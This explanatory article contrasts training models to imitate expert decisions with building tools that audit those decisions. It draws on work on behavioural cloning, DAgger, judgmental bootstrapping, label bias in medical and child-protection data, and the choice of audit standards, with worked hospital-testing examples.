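# Auditing expert decisions with machine tools, and how it differs from imitating them

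## Imitating an expert and auditing an expert

Doctors, judges, parole boards and benefits officials make many decisions under uncertainty and leave records of them. Researchers use these records in two ways. Some train an imitation model, which predicts or reproduces the choice an expert would make in a given case. Others build an audit tool, which compares a decision an expert has made, or has drafted but not yet carried out, with a standard for what the decision should have been. If the decision departs from the standard, the tool reports the difference, and this report is called a flag.

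Imitating an expert and auditing an expert often start from the same data and statistical methods, so they are easily confused. A hospital's records of who came to the emergency department and who got a heart test can train a model that orders tests as the hospital's doctors do. The same records, joined to what later happened to the patients, can help to show which of the doctors' orders were mistakes. In the lecture slides *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer describes automating human judgement as the usual programme for machine learning in medicine so far. He says automation cuts cost and removes noise, but also replicates the problems in the judgement it copies. Auditing aims to find those problems, and unlike imitation, it requires a defensible account of what the right decision was.

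### One notation for both

Let x be the recorded facts of a case, such as a patient's age, symptoms and earlier diagnoses, and let z be facts that only the expert sees, such as how ill the patient looks. Let a be the expert's action (to test or not) and y the outcome (whether the artery was blocked). The split between x and z follows *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a study of heart-attack testing in which the physician sees both but the data contain only x.

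An imitation model estimates P(a | x), the probability that the expert would choose action a given the recorded facts x. It is trained to predict the experts' past actions, which serve as labels. After training, it needs only a new patient's record x to return the most likely action or a probability for each possible action. The natural measure of success is agreement, or how often the output matches what an expert did, so neither training nor evaluation uses the outcome y.

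An audit tool takes the recorded facts x, the expert's action a and a standard, and returns a verdict on a. It can therefore be used only once the expert has at least drafted a decision. The standard may be an outcome, a written rule, a panel's judgement or usual practice. If it is an outcome, the tool will usually estimate P(y | x), for instance the risk that a patient with these recorded facts has a blocked artery, and reach its verdict by comparing that risk with what the doctor did. Such a tool should be judged by whether the decisions it flags were actually worse than the ones it passes, since agreement with experts is a poor measure of it.

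Neither the imitation model nor the audit includes z, the information the doctor had that is missing from the record x. For an imitation model, this mostly reduces accuracy. Two patients with identical records may get different treatment because of something the doctor noticed, and the model can only average over them. The omission is more serious for an audit, because a decision that looks wrong given x may be right given x and z. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) approaches this problem of private information as a statistical test of conditional independence.

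One study can use both kinds of model. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm on defendants' behaviour and another on judges' decisions. They used the second to explain how the judges decided, and concluded from it that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. An imitation model can therefore help with an audit, because it summarises what experts do and researchers can compare that summary with the outcomes.

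The line between imitation and auditing can also blur by accident. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. Using only demographic data, information available at admission and first-day charges, their models came close to the performance of published models that used full electronic records. They reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, where AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. First-day charges largely reflect what clinicians ordered, so a model can be trained to predict the outcome y and still draw much of its accuracy from the clinicians' decisions a. Such a model would be a bad standard for an audit meant to find overlooked patients, because a patient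 whom no doctor had worried about would get a low predicted risk partly for that reason.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department with symptoms that could mean a blocked coronary artery. Of these, 600 have typical chest pain, and 5% of them have a blockage. The other 400 have vague symptoms such as nausea or weakness, and 10% of them have a blockage. Doctors test 80% of the chest-pain patients and 10% of the vague-symptom patients. These numbers are invented, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer report a similar pattern in real data, where doctors test patients with chest pain too much and some high-risk patients too little. Suppose also that the test finds every blockage and that the doctors have no private information, so their choice of whom to test within each group is as good as random.

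There are 70 blockages to find, 30 among the chest-pain patients and 40 among the others. The doctors run 480 tests on chest-pain patients and find 24 blockages, then run 40 tests on vague-symptom patients and find 4. In total, they run 520 tests and miss 42 blockages.

The doctors usually test patients with chest pain and usually don't test those with vague symptoms. If an imitation model is trained on these decisions and outputs the doctors' most likely choice, it tests all 600 chest-pain patients and none of the 400 others. It imitates the doctors well, agreeing with them in 840 of the 1,000 cases, but it misses 40 blockages, all in the vague-symptom group. If it instead chose at random in the doctors' own proportions, it would on average match their 520 tests and 42 misses.

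An audit against outcomes starts from the two blockage rates. It can use a modest standard, that patients at higher risk should be tested before patients at lower risk. The doctors didn't meet that standard, because they left 360 patients with vague symptoms untested while testing 480 people at half the risk. If the hospital keeps to 520 tests but gives the first 400 to the vague-symptom patients and the remaining 120 to chest-pain patients, it finds 40 blockages in the first group and 6 in the second, and misses 24.

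| | Chest-pain patients tested (of 600) | Vague-symptom patients tested (of 400) | Total tests | Blockages missed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 480 | 40 | 520 | 42 |
| Imitation model, likeliest choice | 600 | 0 | 600 | 40 |
| Same number of tests, reallocated after the audit | 120 | 400 | 520 | 24 |

The improvement comes from the choice of standard, not from a better algorithm. If the auditor had used the doctors' usual practice as the standard, the tool would have flagged the 120 untested chest-pain patients and the 40 tested vague-symptom patients. A hospital that acted on those flags would cancel the 40 tests with the highest yield and get the same result as the imitation model, with 600 tests and 40 misses.

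Imitation can also improve on the experts. Suppose the two blockage rates in the example are swapped, so that chest pain carries the 10% risk and vague symptoms the 5%, while the doctors' habits stay the same. There are now 80 blockages. The doctors miss 30 of them with 520 tests, and the imitation model misses 20 with 600, the fewest anyone could miss with that many tests and these records. The doctors' general tendency is sound here but they apply it erratically, so a model that follows it consistently does better. Whether imitation helps therefore depends on whether the experts' general tendency is sound, and we can't tell that from P(a | x), which is the same in both cases.

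The audit's result depends on its assumption about doctors' private information. If doctors could tell at the bedside which patients with vague symptoms were safe to leave untested, the 360 they didn't test might contain far fewer than 36 blockages, and the reallocation would waste tests on them. A real hospital would struggle to check this because it has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test, a problem known as selective labels.

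### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive

Decision theory has older terms that help keep the two uses apart. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky separated three kinds of analysis that other writers had often reduced to two. Descriptive analysis concerns how people actually decide, and a descriptive model should match observed choices. Normative analysis concerns how an ideally rational person would decide. It typically works from axioms, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and a normative model should offer an acceptable idealisation of rational choice. Prescriptive analysis concerns what would help real people, with their limited attention and their regrets, to decide better, and a prescriptive model should improve the decisions of the people who use it.

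One of their illustrations is an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under one treatment, 10 patients in 100 died during treatment and 38 were alive after five years. Under the other, nobody died during treatment, but only 26 were alive after five years. When the figures were given as deaths, 61% of the subjects preferred the treatment with no immediate deaths, compared with 37% when the same figures were given as survivors. A descriptive model has to reproduce this difference. The difference violates the normative rule that the same facts call for the same choice, though the rule doesn't settle which choice was mistaken. The prescriptive problem is how to present the figures to someone who really has to choose. This is difficult because subjects who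 saw both versions together answered much as if they had seen only the deaths.

An imitation model is descriptive. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), which brought this vocabulary into machine learning, uses a model produced by behavioural cloning as its example of a descriptive model. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is supervised learning with the expert's action as the label. An imitation model can support a recommendation only if someone adds the premise that the experts chose well. That premise may be true, as in the swapped version of the hospital example, but it has to come from outside the model.

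An audit tool compares what the expert did, a descriptive fact, with a normative standard, and its purpose is prescriptive, to improve decisions. "Normative" is used a little loosely here, since a hospital's written rule is not an axiom of rationality, but the rule serves the same function in the comparison. This activity could be called prescriptive evaluation, though the phrase is only a description and not the name of a school or method.

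Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, gives two reasons for keeping normative, descriptive and prescriptive models apart, and both apply to audits. First, if researchers assume people are rational and derive the norm from what people do, they are likely to conclude that people are rational and that nothing needs improving. An audit that takes its standard from common practice runs this risk whenever the whole profession shares an error. Second, trying to follow a norm can be self-defeating, because working out the ideal answer takes time and the better answer may not be worth it. Researchers therefore often apply the normative model, while the people they study do better with a simpler rule.

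The hospital example shows that an audit's flags can be correct and still be poor advice. Of the 360 patients the audit flags, 324 have no blockage. Each flag is correct by the audit's standard, because the patient had twice the risk of others who got the test. But a doctor who follows up the flags one by one will get a negative result nine times out of ten, and may well stop reading them.

### Advising, replacing, and auditing an AI system

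A tool that advises gives its output before the expert has decided. It works from x alone, and the expert then chooses a with the advice in view. The same estimate of P(y | x) is advice if the doctor sees it when the patient arrives, and part of an audit if it is compared with the doctor's order afterwards. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) makes this distinction for medicine. In what it calls the triage model, the algorithm's judgement comes before the clinician's, and in the auditing model it comes after. The paper's simplest audit compares the clinician's diagnosis with a list of diagnoses that the algorithm rates as plausible, and flags it only if it is not on the list. This allows considerable disagreement, whereas an adviser would normally have put one diagnosis first.

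It matters whether experts decide before or after seeing the machine's answer, because the answer can change the judgement an auditor wants to examine. Grote and Keeling warn that an algorithm's pre-screening may encourage confirmation bias and make it hard for clinicians to assess a patient independently. Once a doctor has seen the machine's answer, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. An audit begins with a judgement the expert reached alone, though Grote and Keeling see a fine line between that kind of support and paternalistic interference.

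They also classify as auditing a proposed system that would detect fatigue in clinicians, modelled on an ankle sensor that recognised tiredness after heavy lifting with 90% accuracy. This falls outside the definition of auditing used above because the system would not take a decision as input or assess one, although it might help an auditor choose which decisions to check.

Replacement means that the machine's output becomes the action. It is separable from imitation, though people tend to associate the two. Kleinberg and colleagues imitated judges to understand them, and a hospital could hand its testing decisions to a model of P(y | x) that was not trained on doctors' orders. A separate literature, including *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), addresses when to replace people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner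 and colleagues (2025) offer a method for comparing a human alone, a human with AI advice and an AI alone. The word "prescriptive" can mislead here, because *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* (2021) uses it for models that stipulate what to do in a new case, such as which therapy to give or whether to hire an applicant. Such a model might advise or replace an expert, but evaluating a decision that the expert has already made is a different task.

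"Auditing" often refers to checking the machine instead of the expert. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the word for a system that flags a model's untrustworthy predictions and sends those cases to a human expert. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, which concerns hospital readmission within 30 days, an auditor model uses the AI's predicted probability, the AI's uncertainty and the clinician's own prediction to decide whether to withhold the AI's prediction. The statistics resemble those of an expert audit, but here the human's judgement helps to determine whether the machine is wrong.

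That arrangement assumes that the human's judgement is consistent enough to rely on. *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay in Behavioral Scientist, applies to people the demands usually made of algorithms. It cites a finding that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two ratings had a correlation of only 0.63. A model trained to copy such ratings learns from inconsistent labels, and an AI system that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

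## Models trained to copy expert choices

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning starts from a list of past cases. For each case i, the list holds the recorded facts x_i and the action a_i that the expert took. The developer picks a family of models, such as logistic regressions or neural networks, each of which turns the facts x into a probability π(a | x) for every possible action. A training algorithm then searches the family for the model that gives the highest probability to what the experts actually did. The usual measure of misfit is the logarithmic loss,

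L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log π(a_i | x_i),

where n is the number of cases and the sum runs over all of them. If a doctor ordered a test and the model had given testing a probability of 0.8, the case adds 0.22 to the sum. If the model had given it only 0.1, the case adds 2.30, so confident disagreement with the expert costs most.

With enough cases and a flexible enough model family, the loss is lowest when π(a | x) equals P(a | x). In the hospital example, the trained model would give testing a probability of 0.8 for patients with chest pain and 0.1 for patients with vague symptoms. Because the loss does not depend on the outcome y, training would produce the same model if every test had come back negative.

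The method is popular because it works with any supervised learning algorithm, the data often exist already, and nobody has to write down what the decision is for. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) say imitation learning has achieved state-of-the-art results in several applications, and recommend it for complex robots that standard control methods can't handle.

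### How small errors compound

Ordering a heart test is a single decision, but other expert tasks, such as adjusting a drip hour by hour, are sequences in which each action affects what the expert sees next. Supervised learning normally assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A cloned model's actions change the cases it receives, which breaks this assumption. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the sequence's length.

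The reasoning is short. Let T be the number of decisions in the sequence, known as the horizon, and let each decision cost at most 1 if it goes wrong. Suppose that, in the situations an expert's own conduct leads to, the model disagrees with the expert with probability ε. Until its first disagreement the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε. After that, the patient may be in a condition that no expert's patient was ever in. The training data hold no guidance for it, and in the worst case all the remaining decisions go wrong, including the one at step t. There are T − t + 1 of these. Adding up over every possible t gives

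ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. A model whose mistakes had no effect on later situations would lose only Tε.

If a model has a 1% chance of erring at each hourly decision and never recovers from an error, it will be off course for an average of 0.53 decisions out of 10, and 1.97 out of 20. Doubling the number of decisions therefore nearly quadruples the number made off course. If someone corrected each error immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

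Growth of T²ε in the extra cost is the worst case. Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems where it occurs, so nobody can prove a better general guarantee from ε alone. The extra cost grows more slowly when a patient's condition tends to return to normal after a small mistake.

### Asking the expert along the way

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects expert advice about the situations the model itself reaches. The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a model on the record. The model then performs the task, mistakes included, while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new model on all of it and repeats the cycle, then keeps whichever model does best on a validation test. In early rounds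 the expert may take some of the actions, because a poor first model can end up in situations that a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available model in the situations that the trained models reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can recover from any wrong action within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

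DAgger requires a half-trained model to act and make mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game. In a hospital, the model would have to treat patients so that doctors could label the results, unless someone built a simulator good enough to stand in for the patients. If the doctor acts and the model only proposes, the data never include the consequences of the model's mistakes. DAgger also makes the copy more faithful without improving the expert, so errors the expert makes consistently remain after every round.

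Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed that plain behavioural cloning has better guarantees than the T² result had suggested. They counted errors over whole sequences instead of single steps. In the simplest version of the argument, the developer has M candidate models, one of which is the rule the expert follows. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a sequence with probability p will match all n recorded sequences with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). A candidate that matches them all is therefore unlikely to have a p much above (log M)/n, however long the sequences are. If the loss on a whole sequence is at most R, the expected loss is at most about R(log M)/n. When every step can add up to 1 to the loss, R equals T and this bound grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does with DAgger under favourable conditions. When only the final result counts,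 R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who held the error rate per step fixed at ε. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the sequence could then rise to Tε, and a loss of up to T for each sequence with a mistake gives T²ε. Foster and colleagues showed that this chance need not rise with T if the learner sees enough complete sequences. They also showed that querying the expert cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the family of models. Their result requires the family to contain the expert's own rule. That condition will often fail in medicine, because a doctor who acts on private information z is not following any rule based on x alone.

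### Models of a judge

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before anyone trained a model to copy a human driver. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, and found that the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trace the current use of machine learning in expert decisions partly to this research. They add that such comparisons typically assume that the recorded outcome captures everything the expert was trying to achieve.

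The statistical rules in Meehl's comparisons were fitted to outcomes, but in 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to experts' judgements. He had 29 clinicians' judgements of whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, all based on the patients' scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the same scores. The average clinician's judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the average formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The formulas had no information that the clinicians lacked, and Goldberg fitted them without using the diagnoses. Replacing a judge with a statistical model of that judge's past judgements became known as judgmental bootstrapping.

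Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them as students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. Both figures cover only admitted applicants, because teachers never rated the rejected ones.

A small calculation explains how a copy can beat the original. Suppose a doctor rates the severity of each patient's illness on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating is the true severity plus two errors. One is a bias b, which recurs whenever the same recorded facts recur. The other is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², which comes from tiredness, mood or the order of the day's patients. The doctor's mean squared error is then

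b² + σ².

A model fitted to thousands of these ratings predicts the doctor's average rating for a given set of facts. The random errors cancel in the average but the bias remains, so the model's mean squared error is b². If the doctor rates patients with vague symptoms 6 points too low, and the random error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the doctor's mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, a typical error of 10 points. The model's mean squared error is 36, a typical error of 6 points, and more ratings from the same doctor won't reduce it further.

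Suppose now that severity varies among patients with identical records, with a variance of τ², and that the doctor can see this variation at the bedside but the model cannot. The model's mean squared error becomes b² + τ². If the standard deviation τ is 5 points, the model's error is 61, which is still lower than the doctor's. If τ is 10 points, the model's error is 136, which is higher than the doctor's. A model of a judge therefore outperforms the judge when the judge's inconsistency adds more error than the judge's private information removes. The bias b does not affect this comparison because the model and the judge share it in full, so a hospital could find that its model is more accurate than its doctors without learning how biased either is.

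Experts can be very inconsistent. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63. If their random errors were independent and equally large on both occasions, those errors made up 37% of the variance in their ratings. Experts can also have large systematic biases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart-attack testing found suggestive evidence that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain. Fitting one model to many doctors averages out the habits that differ between them, but it keeps any habit that the profession shares.

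Later work also cast doubt on how much of the judge's skill a bootstrapped formula captures. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried linear formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. These had average correlations of 0.30 on Goldberg's patients and 0.39 on the Oregon students, nearly matching the models of the clinicians and clearly beating the model of the committee. Much of the benefit seems to come from applying sensible variables consistently, and a judge's particular weights may add little. A formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses reached 0.46 on Goldberg's data, so copying the clinicians had captured only a small part of the improvement that the test scores allowed.

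### When the label is a doctor's decision

Goldberg knew that he was modelling clinicians, but a developer can do so unintentionally by training a model to predict disease using labels from clinicians' records. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) explains why this matters.

Their argument begins with the event in the body that a hospital would like to predict, such as a clot that blocks an artery in the brain. The record contains a diagnosis instead of that event, and a patient gets a diagnosis of stroke only after noticing symptoms, seeking care and meeting a doctor who suspects a stroke and tests for it. The label y therefore depends on biology, the patient's behaviour and the doctor's judgement.

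The recorded facts x are produced in the same way. An entry for sinusitis means that somebody had sinusitis, went to a doctor and received a diagnosis, which the clinic recorded, perhaps for billing. Someone with the same symptoms who stayed at home has no entry. According to the 2017 paper's abstract, in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly".

People also differ in how readily they seek care, and doctors differ in whom they test, for reasons unrelated to the risk of stroke. Anything associated with frequent use of health care will therefore help to predict a stroke diagnosis, whether or not it has any connection with clots. An algorithm that minimises its error in predicting diagnoses will use predictors of being diagnosed as readily as predictors of being ill. If a hospital then directs tests to the patients with the highest scores, some of those tests will go to people who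 already get many. The paper's title names two things that a model can automate in this way, moral hazard (the economist's term for the extra care people use when insurance pays for it) and error (the doctor's misjudgement of who needs testing).

To illustrate the problem, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict stroke from patients' earlier records and looked at its strongest predictors. Some were what a neurologist would expect, such as a previous stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease. Others were odd, including accidental injury, a breast finding, screening for colon cancer and sinusitis. These odd predictors all mark people who go to the doctor and get examined.

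The illustration makes the argument plausible but doesn't measure the size of the problem. Predictive models often give weight to odd variables that happen to correlate with something else, and an accidental fall might be an early sign of neurological trouble. A list of predictors can't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from illness and how much from contact with doctors. To separate the two, a researcher needs a measure of stroke that doesn't depend on who sought care.

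The abstract also makes the stronger claim that algorithms can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them. In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 people each have 200 strokes in a year. Doctors diagnose 80% of the strokes in the first group, which uses a lot of health care, and 40% in the second. Doctors therefore record 160 strokes in the first group and 80 in the second, and a model trained on those records rates the first group at twice the risk. The hospital uses the scores to send extra scans to the first group, and doctors there now diagnose 95% of strokes. The next year's records show 190 strokes in the first group and 80 in the second, so the retrained model puts the risk ratio at almost 2.4, although the true ratio is still 1. Testing the model on held-out records would not expose the mistake, because the held-out labels come from the same doctors.

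Some developers choose expert labels deliberately. Obermeyer (2023) argues in a later set of slides that machine learning has fully adopted a "human labels" approach, and cites a system that grades retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease, along with many studies of electrocardiograms and digital pathology. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the retinal system, built by a team at Google, as at least as accurate as physicians. But because such systems also copy physicians' errors, Obermeyer would train on a physical finding instead, such as a blockage seen when a cardiologist examines the coronary arteries with a catheter. The drawback is that 98 to 99% of the patients never had the test, according to his slides.

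### Knee pain

A study of knee X-rays shows the effect of changing the label a model is trained to predict. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays show equally severe osteoarthritis. Radiologists measure that severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that dates from 1957 and is based on features such as narrowing of the joint. Some wondered whether the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes the other possibility, that the grade may not capture everything in the knee that causes pain.

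A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not have tested that idea, since it would have learned to overlook the same features. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. Each observation paired an X-ray with a score from a standard knee pain questionnaire. According to a review by Lötsch, Ultsch and colleagues (2022), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the researchers developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. Pierson and colleagues set aside the data from those 1,295 people before doing any analysis and chose their main tests before looking at that data, which guards against picking a flattering result afterwards.

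They then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with equal severity. The gap shrank by 9% (95% confidence interval 3 to 16%) when they used the radiologists' grade to define severity, and by 43%, or 4.7 times as much (interval 3.2 to 11.8), when they used the network's prediction. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Both measures came from X-rays, so the images contained information about pain that the grade left out.

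When the researchers removed all the Black patients from the training set, or all the patients with lower incomes or less education, the network predicted pain less well and explained less of the disparities than networks trained on diverse sets of the same size.

More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and reported pain is not a perfect label either, because people describe the same sensation differently. A network can also reduce the gap by using any visible feature that correlates with both race and pain, even if it doesn't cause the pain. The study doesn't show that patients would do better if surgeons relied on the new score. But severity grades influence who is offered a knee replacement, and a model that copied them accurately would have carried the same blind spot into that decision.

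### What expert choices contain that outcomes lack

The knee study worked because the researchers could get a better label by asking patients how much their knees hurt. In many fields, the recorded outcome is a worse guide than the expert's decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is true of child-protection hotlines in the United States. A call worker hears a report of possible abuse or neglect and decides whether to send a social worker to the home. Some agencies give the call worker a risk score from a model trained to predict whether the authorities will later place the child in foster care.

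Removal is a sign of danger, but many children at risk need other help. A visit may lead to drug treatment for a family, for example, without anyone taking the child away. The call worker's decision takes such cases into account, but the recorded outcome leaves them out. If workers followed the score closely, the agency would mainly visit families whose children it was going to remove, and families might reasonably come to see it as an adversary. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a well-known health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. Black patients in the United States often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so such an algorithm can put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

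Expert choices are also recorded for cases that have no observed outcomes. If call workers always screen out a certain kind of call, those calls are never investigated, and the data contain no outcomes for them. Statistical corrections for selective labels can't help here, because they generally work only if every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. The workers' decisions are then the only evidence in the records, and they may be good evidence if the workers dismiss those calls because they know the calls are harmless.

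An expert's choices may reflect aims that the data don't measure. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer these aims from behaviour, while an imitation model reproduces their effects along with the expert's mistakes. To keep more of the aims and fewer of the mistakes, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed learning from experts' decisions where the experts agree with one another, and from recorded outcomes everywhere else.

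Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can observe agreement directly, and the method has to infer it. A first model learns to predict the workers' decisions from the facts of the call. For each case where this model is confident, the method uses influence functions to estimate how much each worker's past decisions contributed to the prediction. Influence functions calculate how a model's output would change if particular training cases counted for more or less. If the confident prediction depends on the decisions of many workers, the method treats the case as one on which workers agree. If it depends on one or two people, it may only reflect their personal habits. A second model then trains with the workers' decision as the label in cases of inferred agreement and the recorded outcome as the label in the rest. The paper also describes versions that leave the labels unchanged and use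 the inferred agreement when a new case arrives.

In hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that models trained on foster placement did not pick up. The mixed labels significantly improved precision on those cases, meaning that a larger share of the cases the model picked out belonged in that group. Earlier research had generally found that experts agree rather poorly with one another, but this method needs them to agree on only some cases, and they did so on a sizeable share of the hotline data.

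This approach depends on agreement being a sign that the experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this a crucial assumption and accept that it can fail, because experts may agree when they share a false belief or a prejudice. The data can't show whether it holds, since checking the experts against the recorded outcome would assume that they should have been aiming at that outcome. The researchers suggest comparing how often the inferred agreement favours one demographic group over another, as a warning sign rather than proof, and leave the final decision to people who know the field.

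The method could go wrong in the hospital example, where the doctors left 90% of the patients with vague symptoms untested. If all the doctors shared this habit and the method counted any prediction above 85% as confident, it would infer that they agreed and take "don't test" as the correct label for those patients. It would ignore the test results of the 40 who did get tested, even though they had blockages at twice the rate of the patients with chest pain.

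## The standards a decision can be judged against

If a hospital's doctors all leave the same kind of patient untested, the hospital can discover the mistake only by comparing their decisions with a standard other than their usual practice. An auditor can compare a decision with the outcome that followed, a written rule, a panel's judgement, the statistical norm (what most experts did in similar cases) or the answer from a solver far stronger than any expert. These standards often give different results for the same decision, and each is wrong in some cases.

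### The outcome that followed

Under the simplest outcome standard, a decision was wrong if the result was bad. An auditor who applies this standard to single cases confuses bad decisions with bad luck. Suppose that missing a blocked artery is as bad as paying for 50 tests, so a test is worthwhile when the risk of a blockage is above 2%. One doctor sends home 1,000 patients who each have a 1% risk. All 1,000 decisions are right, but the audit flags about 10 of them because those patients turn out to have a blockage. Another doctor sends home 1,000 patients who each have a 10% risk. All 1,000 decisions are wrong, but the audit flags only about 100, because the other 900 or so patients turn out to have no blockage.

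People easily make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions that differed only in outcome, and the students rated the same decision as better when the patient did well.

An auditor can address this by grouping similar decisions and comparing their blockage rates with the 2% threshold. The first doctor's 1% is below it and the second doctor's 10% is well above it. The groups have to be large enough, because a doctor who sends home 10 patients, each with a 10% risk of a blockage, has a 35% chance of missing none. With 50 such patients, the chance falls to 0.5%. To judge a single decision, an auditor has to use the predicted risk P(y | x), which depends only on facts recorded at the time. Even then, outcomes may be missing for untested patients, or the recorded outcome may leave out something the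 expert was right to care about.

### A written rule

A written rule maps the recorded facts x to a set of permitted actions R(x). The audit tool flags the expert's action a if it is not in R(x). Experts can know the rule in advance, and the tool can cite the clause behind each flag and check a decision before its outcome is known.

The standard fails for patients the rule was not written for. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues imagined a 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease, and found that following the published guidelines for each disease would mean taking 12 medicines. An audit against those guidelines would flag a doctor who sensibly left some of them out, and pass a doctor who prescribed all 12 without considering how they might interact. If many doctors depart from a guideline and give the same reason, the guideline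 may need an exception, or the doctors may share an error.

Someone also has to decide whether a rule's terms apply to a case, and people's answers depend on how an auditor asks the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty people labelled each item in each version of the task.

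In the descriptive version, the labellers never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller reported any of them. In the normative version, the labellers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer.

The two versions ought to agree, because each rule depends only on the three features. But the descriptive version produced more violations under all four rules. The share of labellers who found a violation differed on average by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The two versions differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and on 63% of the meals that divided the labellers most. Telling the descriptive labellers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an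 office or school, did not remove the difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of whether an item broke the rule. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. A benefits office that built a rule-checker from descriptive labels could therefore flag decisions that its own staff would have let pass under the same rule.

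The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they must say whether someone broke a rule, because a false accusation does harm. They leave open which way of judging is correct. The labellers were online workers, not judges or officials. The researchers also chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller in a random sample of cases.

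### A panel's judgement

With a panel standard, several experts review a case independently and the auditor treats their majority view as the right decision. This reduces the effect of individual errors. If each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority view is right 90% of the time on a panel of three and 94% on a panel of five. Adding members doesn't correct an error they all share. For instance, a panel of radiologists grading the knee X-rays on the usual scale would have missed the same signs of pain as a single radiologist.

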